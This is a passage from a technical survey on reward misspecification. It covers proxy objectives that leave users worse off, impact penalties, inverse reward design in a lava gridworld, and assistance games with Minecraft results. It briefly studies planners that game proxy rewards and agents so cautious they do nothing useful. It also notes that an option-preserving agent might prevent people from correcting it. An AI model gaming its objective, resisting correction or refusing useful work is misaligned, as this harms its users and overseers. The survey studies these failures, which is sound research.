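| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

The proxy rises throughout the table. The owner's value also rises until $a = 5$, so anyone judging the planner by its early results would think it was working well. After that, the owner's value falls. Moving from 9.99 to 9.9999 hours adds less than a hundredth of an hour of drinks and lowers the owner's value to −6.91.

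Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell calculated a similar curve for the video site. They set the user's value to the sum of the four attributes and limited the sum of their squares to 100. With revenue and engagement quality as the proxy, value rose, levelled off and then fell. They also tried every other pair of attributes as the proxy, and each eventually left the user worse off than at the start. The value function is invented, so these calculations illustrate the mechanism but don't measure any real site.

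### When the loss has no limit

The main theorem concerns the set of possible states worth at least $u$ to the user:

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

Suppose this set is compact for every $u$. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to states that are either impossible or worth less than $u$. Then take any $u$, however low, and any continuous proxy that rises with every attribute it mentions but omits some attribute $k$. If the minimum possible level of $k$ is low enough, optimising the proxy eventually takes the user's value to $u$ or below. (If the planner's path never settles, the value may recover temporarily but keeps falling back.) Conversely, if the set is not compact for some $u$, there is a proxy that the planner can optimise without this guaranteed loss.

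The proof goes as follows:

1. Among all possible states worth at least $u$, compactness guarantees that one has the highest proxy score. Call it $s^*$.
2. Starting from $s^*$, take a little of the omitted attribute and spend the freed resources on a mentioned one. This is possible as long as the omitted attribute is above its minimum.
3. The new state has a higher proxy score than $s^*$, so higher scores are achievable.
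4. The planner pushes towards the highest achievable score, so it eventually passes the score of $s^*$. Every state with a higher score than $s^*$ is worth less than $u$, by the choice of $s^*$.

In the café, no state with more than about nine hours of drinks is worth 2.20 or more to the owner. Once the planner goes beyond that, the owner's value must be below 2.20, however the planner searches.

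Changing the café example shows what the unlimited loss depends on:

| Change to the example | Final hours (drinks, cleaning) | Value at the start | Value at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning can't go below 1 hour | 9, 1 | 2.77 | 2.20 |
| Cleaning can't go below 3 hours | 7, 3 | 2.77 | 3.04 |
| Cleaning has its own staff for 8 hours | 10, 8 | 2.77 | 4.38 |
| The owner's value is $a + b$ | 10, 0 | 10 | 10 |
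| The owner's value is $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$ | 10, 0 | 4.24 | 3.16 |
| The planner stops at 6 hours of drinks | 6, 4 | 2.77 | 3.18 |

The user's loss can therefore be unlimited only if the attributes share a resource, an omitted attribute can fall very low, such a fall would be ruinous for the user, and the planner doesn't stop. Even if only the first condition holds, a planner that settles at an optimum leaves every omitted attribute at its minimum. Whether this matters depends on how bad the minimum is.

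### Stopping early

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that limited optimisation can help in a much more general setting. The baseline is the best policy someone could choose without knowing anything about the environment or the user's wishes. For a humanoid robot, this probably means falling over and lying there, which is useless but harmless. Under a mild condition, some proxy beats this baseline if the planner optimises it only gently, even when the proxy contains very little information about the user. The theorem doesn't specify how much optimisation is right. In the café, only someone who knows the owner's full value function could tell that five hours is the right place to stop.

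For a planner with no such limit, Marklund and colleagues calculate how much information a fixed objective would need to be safe:

$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat{r}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\right)$$

The left side is the number of bits the proxy $\hat r$ contains about the user's true preferences $r^*$. $V^\dagger$ is the lowest acceptable value. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of what the user gets when the planner optimises an objective chosen blindly. The function $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two levels are. The term $p$ is the highest chance a capable planner has of bringing about any single outcome. A small $p$ makes the bound large because the objective must rank many fallback outcomes correctly in case the planner cannot achieve the best ones.

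With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, a blind level of 0.01 and $p$ at one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is a manageable amount. Marklund and colleagues call the requirement prohibitive because they are considering much larger numbers. They suggest that, for an agent that maintains a company's software, describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and a sufficient list of fallbacks might need millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. They relax this assumption by grouping outcomes of equal value, and argue that the number of fallbacks might stay just as large. The bound applies only to objectives fixed in advance, and they leave open how much it would help to keep updating the objective.

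### Objectives that mention everything

An objective that includes every attribute the user values can still be unsafe. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) discusses everyday proxies such as test scores for education and GDP for welfare. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), Neth objected that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that omit attributes, when a proxy could also respond to every attribute in a simplified way.

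Cross and colleagues extend the model to proxies of this kind. In some states, no attribute can increase without another decreasing. If one of these states is worth very little to the user, there is a proxy that rewards every attribute and still leads the planner there. Their example is a restaurant whose planner is rewarded for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. If the two have the wrong relative weights, the planner serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

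In the café example, a moderate error in the weights does much less harm than leaving cleaning out. If the proxy is $w \ln a + (1-w)\ln b$, where $w$ is the weight on drinks, the planner settles at $a = 10w$. A weight of 0.7 gives the owner 3.04, which is still better than the starting point. A weight of 0.9 gives 2.20, and the weight has to reach 0.999 before the result falls to −2.30.

An objective can be accurate in almost every case and still lead a planner to a bad outcome. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction where two trains can each go straight or turn, and collide if both turn. The planner's objective matches the operators' values in three of the four cases but gives the collision the highest score. A planner that optimises hard enough will choose the collision. The researchers prove that such objectives exist under several definitions of "nearly correct", but they don't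 estimate how often training would produce one. They also note that one of their constructions is unnatural.

A proxy objective can also go wrong by rewarding an intermediate stage on the way to the goal. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy gives $M$ for reaching the goal and $M/20$ for each step spent at an intermediate stage. Reaching the goal sends the planner back to a starting state that takes a long time to leave. If a full round trip takes 100 steps, it earns roughly $M/100$ per step. Waiting at the intermediate stage earns $M/20$ per step, so the planner stays there and never reaches the goal.

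### Leaving everything else alone

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to let the planner change only the attributes its objective includes. Suppose a café has 15 hours of staff time, with 2 for drinks, 8 for cleaning and 5 for ordering supplies, and the value to the owner is the sum of the logarithms of these hours. The planner's proxy is $\ln a + \ln b$, where $a$ is the hours for drinks and $b$ the hours for cleaning, and it must leave ordering at 5 hours. It does best by giving drinks and cleaning 5 hours each, which raises the owner's value from 4.38 to 4.83. Every gain in the proxy is an equal gain for the owner, because nothing outside the proxy changes.

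This guarantee requires the proxy to weigh the mentioned attributes exactly as the user does. Holding the omitted attributes fixed may also leave the planner nothing to change. In the original two-attribute café, keeping cleaning at 8 hours means keeping drinks at 2. An omitted attribute that was already in a bad state also stays that way.

The planner has to protect attributes that nobody listed, which is difficult in practice. Existing methods try to limit changes to the world as a whole, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

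### Reissuing the objective

In the other remedy, the user checks the state at regular intervals and issues a new proxy, keeps the old one or turns the planner off. Without further assumptions, the only safe choice is to turn it off immediately, because a wasteful planner could cut five hours of cleaning to gain one second of drinks and still raise its proxy score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient planner, which reduces the attributes the proxy omits only as much as it needs to increase the ones it mentions.

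The user then has to choose which attributes to mention. The right choice is the $J$ attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the value gained per unit of shared resource:

$$\text{sensitivity of attribute } i = \frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

In the two-attribute café, drinks start with a sensitivity of 1/2 and cleaning with 1/8, so the owner should reward drinks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, within some distance of the current state, any change that improves such a proxy makes the user better off. The planner's speed times the time between updates must be less than this distance.

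If the planner moves one hour of staff time to drinks each day, the owner's value peaks after three days and is back where it started after six. A planner ten times as fast reaches the peak in about seven hours. Updates also need to come sooner as the allocation nears the peak. Once drinks get 4.9 hours of staff time, the slower planner takes less than five hours to pass the peak and return to the same value, so a fixed update schedule based on the first few days would be too slow.

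The owner has to know which attributes exist, observe their current levels and judge where a small change would matter most, but doesn't have to write down a complete value function. Repeated updates to the objective won't help if the owner has never thought of cleaning as something that could run short. The planner must also leave the owner free to make those updates.

With more attributes, this method can get stuck before reaching the best state. Suppose the 15-hour café has 4 hours of drinks, 4 of cleaning and 7 of ordering, and the proxy can include only one attribute. If the owner rewards drinks, the planner might take the time from ordering, which would raise the owner's value, or from cleaning, which would lower it. The guarantee no longer applies, even though the owner's value is 4.72 and could reach 4.83.

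Combining the two remedies solves this. At each update, the user gives the planner a proxy covering the most and least sensitive attributes, and the planner leaves the others unchanged. The first proxy would move drinks and ordering to 5.5 hours each while cleaning stayed at 4. The next would cover cleaning and one of the other two, moving both to 4.75, and further updates would bring all three closer to 5 hours. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best possible state if $U$ is concave (extra amounts are worth no more than earlier ones) and $C$ is convex. The process requires everything that each remedy requires, including a planner that can leave unlisted attributes unchanged.

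In the proof, the user's values stay the same and only the state changes. The planner could also learn of a change in the user's values from a new proxy, but the theorem doesn't cover this.

### Preparing for an objective that comes later

Replacing the proxy can't undo permanent damage. If the planner has thrown away the café's cleaning equipment, rewarding cleaning next week won't bring it back. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore examines what a planner should do if it expects to learn the true objective only later.

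They describe the situation as a delayed specification game, a kind of assistance game in which the planner starts with a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over reward functions. At a random step $t$ the user reveals the true one, $R$, in full. The planner gets no other evidence before then, and afterwards it simply maximises $R$. A policy $\pi$ for the waiting period is worth

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\!\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^{i}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\bar R(s_i)]\right] + \mathbb{E}_{t,\pi}\!\left[\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s_t,\gamma)\right]$$

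where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and $\bar R$ is the average of the possible reward functions. The first term is the reward to expect while waiting. The second is the planner's ability to do well once it knows the objective:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\!\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

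Here $V^{*}_{R}$ is the highest total reward obtainable from state $s$ if $R$ is the true objective. POWER is high when the planner could still do well on most of the objectives it considers possible.

Suppose an office robot can save 1 point by taking a shortcut that permanently locks a door. There is a 20% chance that the user will turn out to want a parcel from behind the door. Fetching it would then earn 10 points, while fetching an unwanted parcel would lose 3. The robot shouldn't fetch the parcel without knowing whether the user wants it, since it would lose 0.4 points on average. If the user reveals the objective in time, an open door is worth 2 points on average. Ignoring the discount, the robot should leave the door open if it thinks the user is more likely than not to reveal the objective in time.

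The calculation becomes simpler if the user has the same probability $p$ of revealing the objective at each step. Turner and colleagues prove that the planner can then treat the waiting period as an ordinary Markov decision process with the reward function

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar R(s) + p\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\!\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)\right]$$

and a discount of $(1-p)\gamma$. As $p$ approaches zero, keeping options open loses its value and the planner should maximise the average reward.

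Writing down $\mathcal{D}$ is itself difficult. An earlier method, attainable utility preservation, avoids this by using a set of $n$ auxiliary objectives, which can be random. It subtracts a penalty from the ordinary reward:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q^{*}_{i}(s,a)-Q^{*}_{i}(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

$Q^{*}_{i}(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could still get on auxiliary objective $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, is large when an action greatly changes what the agent could achieve on the auxiliary objectives.

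Turner and colleagues tested this method in two small grid worlds. The direct route to the goal permanently pushes a crate into a corner in one world and runs into a person in the other. They revealed a new objective at step 10 and compared the cautious agent's total score with that of an ordinary agent.

| Objective revealed at step 10 | Cautious agent's lead, crate | Cautious agent's lead, person |
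|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random objectives, average | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Reach the goal without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The exact opposite of that objective | −2 | −20 |

The large leads are unsurprising, since the method's designers intended it to pass these tests. The results on random objectives are more informative. The cautious agent did better on 78% of them in the crate world but only 49% in the world with the person, and the researchers don't know why the two differ. They also haven't proved that the method solves their game.

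### The cost of caution

The main drawback is that a cautious planner may do nothing useful. Turner's (2022) doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes a version of the penalty scaled so that ending the task incurs a penalty of exactly $\lambda$, because the agent can then achieve none of its auxiliary objectives. Reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the task, so the total is $1-\lambda$. The agent never reaches the goal if $\lambda$ is above 1, but it goes back to pushing the crate into the corner if $\lambda$ is too low. Turner suggests starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent becomes useful.

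Later papers set the balance differently. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts $\lambda$ while the system runs and gives guarantees on how often violations occur. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks reversibility above the task, so no amount of task reward can outweigh a loss of reversibility.

The penalty also depends on what the agent compares its actions with. In Turner's experiments, an agent that compared the world with its starting state stopped a moving pallet from reaching the person waiting for it. Another compared the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted, so it rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward and put the vase back to be destroyed. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems.

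Even then, the penalty doesn't distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones, so if the user wants some old furniture destroyed, the agent is penalised for the options it loses. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also points out that these methods protect the agent's own options. A robot that wakes a sleeping colleague can still do everything it could do before, so the penalty may be close to zero. Turner and colleagues add that an agent trying to keep its options open might prevent people from correcting it.

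The delayed specification game also assumes that the user reveals the objective once, completely and correctly. After that, the planner has no reason to keep other options open. If the user later changes their mind, the planner may already have ruled out what they now want.

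## Treating a written reward function as evidence of what its author wanted

To keep the right options open, a planner needs evidence of which objectives the user might have, and the reward function the user has already written is one source. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a planner should infer from it a range of true reward functions that would explain why someone wrote it, and plan cautiously where these differ. Marklund and colleagues also treat the true reward as unknown to the machine, but the machine in their model maximises the written one anyway.

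### Working backwards from the written reward

Designers usually test a reward function in a few training environments and adjust it until the machine behaves well there. Inverse reward design assumes that the functions designers write tend to produce the behaviour they actually want in those environments. The written function is then evidence about how to behave in those environments, but may provide no evidence about situations the designer never considered.

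The method describes each route $\xi$ by a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of squares of each terrain it crosses. A reward function is a list of weights $w$, and a route earns $w^\top\phi(\xi)$. The designer's true weights are $w^*$ and the written ones are $\tilde w$. The planner first works out how a robot maximising $\tilde w$ would behave in the training environment $\tilde M$, and records the average features of that behaviour as $\tilde\phi$. It then assumes that the designer writes $\tilde w$ with probability

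$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right)$$

where $\beta$ sets how good the designer is at writing reward functions. At $\beta=0$ the written function contains no information. Bayes' rule turns this likelihood into a posterior, the probability of each candidate $w$ given what the designer wrote:

$$P(w^*=w \mid \tilde w,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w),\qquad \tilde Z(w)=\int \exp\left(\beta\, w^\top\phi_{v}\right)dv$$

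$P(w)$ is the probability before seeing the written function, and $\phi_{v}$ is the behaviour that some other written function $v$ would have produced. The term $\tilde Z(w)$ therefore compares what the designer wrote with everything they could have written. Without it, a candidate that gave high rewards to all behaviour would look like a good explanation of any written function. Similarly, if someone says that some of the apples are red, we infer that not all are, because the speaker could have said "all".

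Calculating $\tilde Z(w)$ exactly is usually impossible, since every alternative $v$ requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One takes a random sample of alternatives and adds up their contributions. The other replaces the alternatives with all possible routes:

$$Z(w)=\left(\int \exp\left(w^\top\phi(\xi)\right)d\xi\right)^{\beta}$$

This amounts to pretending that the designer demonstrated the behaviour $\tilde\phi$ a total of $\beta$ times and applying inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour.

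### A map with no lava

Suppose a designer wants a robot to reach a target. The written reward function gives 20 for arriving, −1 for each square of dirt and −4 for each square of grass. It has no entry for lava, so the software scores lava as 0. The training map has two routes, one with six squares of dirt and one with two of dirt and two of grass. The first scores 14 and the second 10, so the robot takes the dirt route, as the designer hoped.

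In this example, four candidates for the true weights are equally likely at the outset and differ only in their weights for grass and lava. To keep the sum short, we assume that the designer could have written only one other reward function, which would have sent the robot over the grass, and that $\beta=1$.

| True weights | Dirt route | Grass route | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
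| Grass −4, lava −10 | 14 | 10 | 0.982 | 33.1% |
| Grass −4, lava 0 | 14 | 10 | 0.982 | 33.1% |
| Grass −4, lava +10 | 14 | 10 | 0.982 | 33.1% |
| Grass 0, lava 0 | 14 | 18 | 0.018 | 0.6% |

The planner now has evidence that the designer minds grass, because a designer who didn't would probably have written the other function. It still can't tell whether the designer minds lava, because no route on the training map crosses any.

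On the test map, the direct route has two squares of dirt and two of lava, and the detour has eight squares of dirt.

| True lava weight | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −2 | 12 |
| 0 | 18 | 12 |
| +10 | 38 | 12 |
| Average | 18 | 12 |
| Worst case | −2 | 12 |

A planner that takes the written function literally scores the direct route at 18 and crosses the lava. A planner that uses the posterior but maximises the average reward also crosses it. Hadfield-Menell made this point in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, saying that the unfamiliar terrain could be a magic carpet, given the robot's information. Uncertainty about the reward keeps the robot off the lava only if the planner is also risk-averse.

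### Planning for the worst case

The risk-averse planner draws a sample of weights $\{w_i\}$ from the posterior and picks the route whose worst score is highest:

$$\xi^*=\arg\max_{\xi}\;\min_{w\in\{w_i\}} w^\top\phi(\xi)$$

In the example, it takes the detour. A stricter version gives each state $s$ its own worst-case score $m(s)$, the lowest that any sampled $w$ assigns to it, and picks the route with the highest total:

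$$\xi^*=\arg\max_{\xi}\sum_{t} m(s_t)$$

This version was much more reliable in preliminary tests. If a map has several unfamiliar terrains, the first rule needs a single sampled $w$ that is pessimistic about all of them, while the second can use a different one for each.

Both rules have a flaw, which Hadfield-Menell found only after a long search when the first attempt at cautious planning failed completely. Adding a constant to all of a candidate's route scores changes neither which route scores highest nor the candidate's posterior probability, so the inference leaves the constant arbitrary. Suppose the candidate with lava at +10 has 50 subtracted from every route's score. It now scores the direct route at −12 and the detour at −38. These are the worst cases for both routes, and −12 is the higher of the two, so the supposedly cautious planner takes the direct route across the lava.

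The solution is to measure every score against a common reference point. If each candidate's score for the training route counts as zero, the worst cases become −16 for the lava and −2 for the detour, and the constant no longer matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. This kind, based on behaviour in the training environment, worked best, perhaps because the test maps resembled the training maps. If the reference is the starting position, the robot tends to stay put when it is very unsure, which would suit a garden robot better than a car on a motorway. In the interview, Hadfield-Menell stressed that someone has to choose this fallback behaviour, because the posterior can't supply it.

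### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated grids. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured how often the robot's route touched lava, comparing a literal planner with cautious planners that used each approximation of $\tilde Z$. There were four versions of the task:

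- In the first, the robot could recognise lava, but the designer hadn't considered it.
- The second gave the robot two sensors that always agreed during training. On the test maps, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other.
- In the third, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. The researchers fitted a reward function to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target squares.
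- The fourth used the same numbers but passed them through a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target.

The cautious planners touched lava less often than the literal one, though the paper shows the rates only in a bar chart. In the first three versions, the method avoided lava fairly reliably, even without a lava detector. The classifier made the task much harder for every planner. It had to give lava one of three familiar labels, and there was a fair chance that it would label at least one lava square as the target.

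No human designer took part in the experiments. In the first two versions, the researchers chose the written reward function at random, and in the other two they used fixed values of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The experiments therefore show what the inference can do when its assumptions about the designer are roughly right, but not that real designers make mistakes of this kind. The researchers acknowledge that their simple error model leaves out systematic biases.

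### What the planner must know about the designer

The inference depends on knowing which environments the designer had in mind. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that the training map included a shortcut across two squares of dirt and two of lava. The written function would have sent the robot across it, and the designer apparently accepted that. If lava were actually worth −10, the crossing would have scored −2 instead of 14, and the likelihood of the written function would be about one in nine million. The planner would conclude that lava is acceptable. Even worst-case planning would be unlikely to help, because the sample of candidate reward functions would almost never include the one that penalises lava. A company that tests household robots in mock living rooms could record which rooms it used, but someone who types a reward function from memory leaves no such record.

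The planner must also know how the designer expected the robot to behave. Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that their example of the confused supervisor and the two switches rules out inverse reward design, because the method looks for one reward function that suits both the intended environment and the real one, and no such function exists in that example.

Third, the candidates must include something close to the true reward. If the robot described terrain only by its amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would penalise lava correctly while treating everything else properly. The planner might not notice this. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) reports a test in which the true reward depended on combinations of features but the inference allowed only weighted sums. The posterior became narrow, but the plans were still poor.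 This limits what the method can do about incomplete proxies, because a planner can be cautious about cleaning in the café only if cleaning affects some feature it can detect. Incomplete proxies can cause unlimited losses under the conditions that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identified.

Caution can lose the robot points even when all these requirements hold. If the red squares on the test map are harmless paving, the robot still takes the detour, because it has the same evidence, and loses 6 points. If the squares are worth 10 points each, it loses 26. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava, and they expected progress to come from asking the designer questions.

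### Asking the designer

A simple way to get more evidence is to have the designer write more than one reward function. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) had people write a separate function for each training environment, then combined the functions by multiplying the likelihoods. In one study, 30 people recruited online adjusted sliders for five grid worlds, either one at a time or all together. The other study involved planning a robot arm's movements near a person and fragile objects. Across the two studies, working on one environment at a time took 51.4% less time and produced 69.8% less regret (the true reward lost compared with the best possible plan) in new environments. In the grid worlds, the researchers showed participants the right route and asked them to write a reward function that produced it, so that study tested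 how well people can translate a known wish into numbers, which is only part of the difficulty.

Mindermann and colleagues ask the designer to choose between reward functions. In their example, Alice is setting up an agent that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Her reward function penalises price and layovers, and the agent correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight from the training examples. Alice doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights, and the agent later buys a cheap one. Ordinary inverse reward design can't prevent this, because the written function shows only that the nonstop flight was best. The active version therefore offers Alice two functions that both ignore layovers. One would buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She prefers the second, which shows that she would pay more to avoid flying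 overnight.

The method picks the question with the highest expected information gain, the one whose answer should reduce the planner's uncertainty most. With simulated designers, a series of small questions, even randomly chosen ones, gave better results than ordinary inverse reward design after about five answers. But the training examples have to contain an overnight flight, because choosing between reward functions can't reveal the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, as lava was.

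He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, address this with software that searches a large pool of simulated traffic scenes for the one that would be most informative. The designer then revises the reward function for that scene. The chosen scenes often looked easy, but in one, the automated car crashed on an almost empty road with two other cars. Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution tried the method over four rounds of design. Their final reward functions led to fewer violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, than those designed with scenes chosen at random or by a simple measure of difficulty. The method can only reveal problems that appear in the pool, so the designer never sees a scene with lava if nobody generates one.

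The robot could also collect examples during real use. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) describes a robot that stores the environments it meets, asks about them in batches and plans cautiously in the meantime. In a simulation that introduced new features with each batch, the robot needed about 40 updates of its posterior to reach the best performance, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start. A program that knew the true reward answered the robot's questions, which would be much harder for a person to answer.

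Liampas also tried a softer kind of caution, which scores each state by its average reward minus $c$ times the variance. In the lava example, lava has an average reward of 0 and a variance of about 67 across the three main candidates, so the robot takes the detour if $c$ is above roughly 0.045. Of the four settings Liampas tested, $c=1$ gave the best balance. But while the posterior was still wide, the cautious robots often stayed near the start and missed much of the reward, a problem known as "blindness to success". With a high enough $c$, a robot could choose an action it knew to be harmful over one that was probably good, because it was certain about the harm.

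### Language models and other evidence

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar posterior to infer the objective a language model has learned, but its evidence is pairs of outputs, one preferred to the other. It criticises existing methods for producing a single, overconfident estimate, and instead starts with a broad distribution over reward weights and updates it using these pairs. If the posterior stays wide, many different objectives would explain the same preferences.

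This helps an auditor see how much the evidence leaves open, but it omits the central step of inverse reward design, which is to interpret a written objective in light of the situations its author had in mind. Applying that step to a prompt would require a model of what the user was picturing while typing, which users rarely state.

### One intent, fixed in advance

Inverse reward design treats $w^*$ as a constant. If the designer decides next month that the robot may walk on the grass, the posterior stays exactly where it was, because the written function and the training map haven't changed. Asking questions improves the estimate of $w^*$ but keeps this assumption. When He and Dragan's designers revise a function, for example, the software treats the old and new versions as evidence about the same true reward:

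$$P_{i+1}(w)\;\propto\;P_i(w)\,P(\tilde w_i\mid w, M_i)$$

Combining the evidence from successive reward functions makes sense if the designer is correcting mistakes, because the earlier functions were attempts to describe the same wish. It can go badly wrong if the wish changes. Suppose the user of the office coffee robot writes a new reward function every morning, and each one shifts the odds between coffee and tea by 55 to 1, about as much as the written function did for grass in the lava example. After five mornings of coffee, the user writes a function for tea. The combined odds still favour coffee by about nine million to one, so the robot brings coffee, whereas a literal planner that maximises only the latest function would bring tea.

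The software could give older evidence less weight, but someone would have to decide how quickly people's wishes go out of date. It could also use newer evidence, such as what the user does while the robot is working.

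## Inferring a user's goal from their actions: the Minecraft building assistant

People's actions reveal what they want, even after they have stopped writing reward functions. Suppose the office robot's user takes a tea bag out of the cupboard. A planner that treats the choice of drink as unknown can use this to decide which drink to bring, while one with a fixed reward for coffee can use it only to predict where the user will go next.

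### The assistance game

The assistance game, in which person and machine share a reward function that only the person knows, is a model of this second kind of planner. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it by a set of states $S$, a set of actions for each player ($A^H$ for the human and $A^R$ for the robot), a set $\Theta$ of possible goals, a discount factor $\gamma$, and a probability distribution from which the game draws the starting state and the goal $\theta$. At each step both players act and both receive $R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)$. The person's policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$ depends on the goal. The machine's policy $\pi_R(a^R \mid h_t)$ can depend only on $h_t$, the history of states and actions so far. If $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the last step, the aim is to maximise

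$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\left[R_1+\gamma R_2+\gamma^{2}R_3+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}R_T\right]$$

Here every reward depends on the user's intent, $\theta$, which the standard planner's formula leaves out. The machine therefore has to maximise a reward it cannot observe.

The idea of inferring a user's goal from their actions grew out of research on software assistants. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) treated the goal as a hidden part of the state, which an assistant could estimate by watching the user work. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) called such problems hidden-goal Markov decision processes. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the person a player who can choose actions partly to inform the machine. Because the two share a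 reward, both benefit when the person teaches and the machine learns, without a separate rule for either. The paper also proves that acting as if alone is not, in general, the person's best strategy.

The machine learns from the person's actions by Bayes' rule. If $b(\theta)$ is the probability it gives to each goal, then after seeing action $a^H$ in state $s$ the new probability is

$$b'(\theta)=\frac{\pi_H(a^H\mid s,\theta)\,b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}\pi_H(a^H\mid s,\theta')\,b(\theta')}$$

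Suppose the office robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the user wants coffee and a 30% chance that they want tea. A user who wants tea would take out the tea bag with probability 0.8. A user who wants coffee would do so with probability 0.2, perhaps to tidy the cupboard or to make tea for someone else. When the robot sees the user take out the tea bag, it raises the probability of tea to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%. The right drink earns 10 points and each of the trip's four steps loses one, so tea now scores 6.3 − 4 = 2.3 and coffee scores −0.3, and the robot brings tea. It has changed its estimate of which drink the user wants while still following the same rule, "10 points for the drink the user wants".

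### Why the game is hard to solve

Updating the belief is easy when there are only two drinks, but choosing the best action is harder because it depends on what the machine might learn later. Every possible sequence of future actions leads to a different belief, and a good plan has to account for all of them. Fern and Tadepalli proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete even if the effects of every action are certain, so no known method solves all such problems quickly as they grow.

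The machine also needs $\pi_H$, a model of how the person behaves under each goal. If the model is wrong, the machine misinterprets the person's actions. For example, a robot that assumed only people who want tea touch tea bags would become certain that someone wanted tea after seeing them move the tea bags once while tidying the cupboard.

Before 2025, researchers had mostly tested assistance games in small grid worlds with about ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted goals closer to those of real users, so they made a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubes.

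### Building a house the assistant can't see

The player has a particular house in mind, and the assistant helps build it without seeing the design. The building site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types (including air). There are more than $10^{400}$ possible designs. The player and the assistant can each move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. This makes over 20,000 actions in total, though usually only a few are possible at any moment. A correct placement or removal earns 1 point, and an incorrect one loses 1. The designs come from a collection of houses that volunteers built in an earlier study, and the assistant is tested on houses that were not used in training.

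The assistant can help in some ways without knowing much about the design. For example, it can dig out a foundation if the player has marked the outline. Decorations are much harder to guess.

The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards of trial runs. They used a simulated player trained to imitate recordings of people, and tested each assistant on 1,000 episodes.

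| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the simulated player | House built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | none |
| PPO, standard version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

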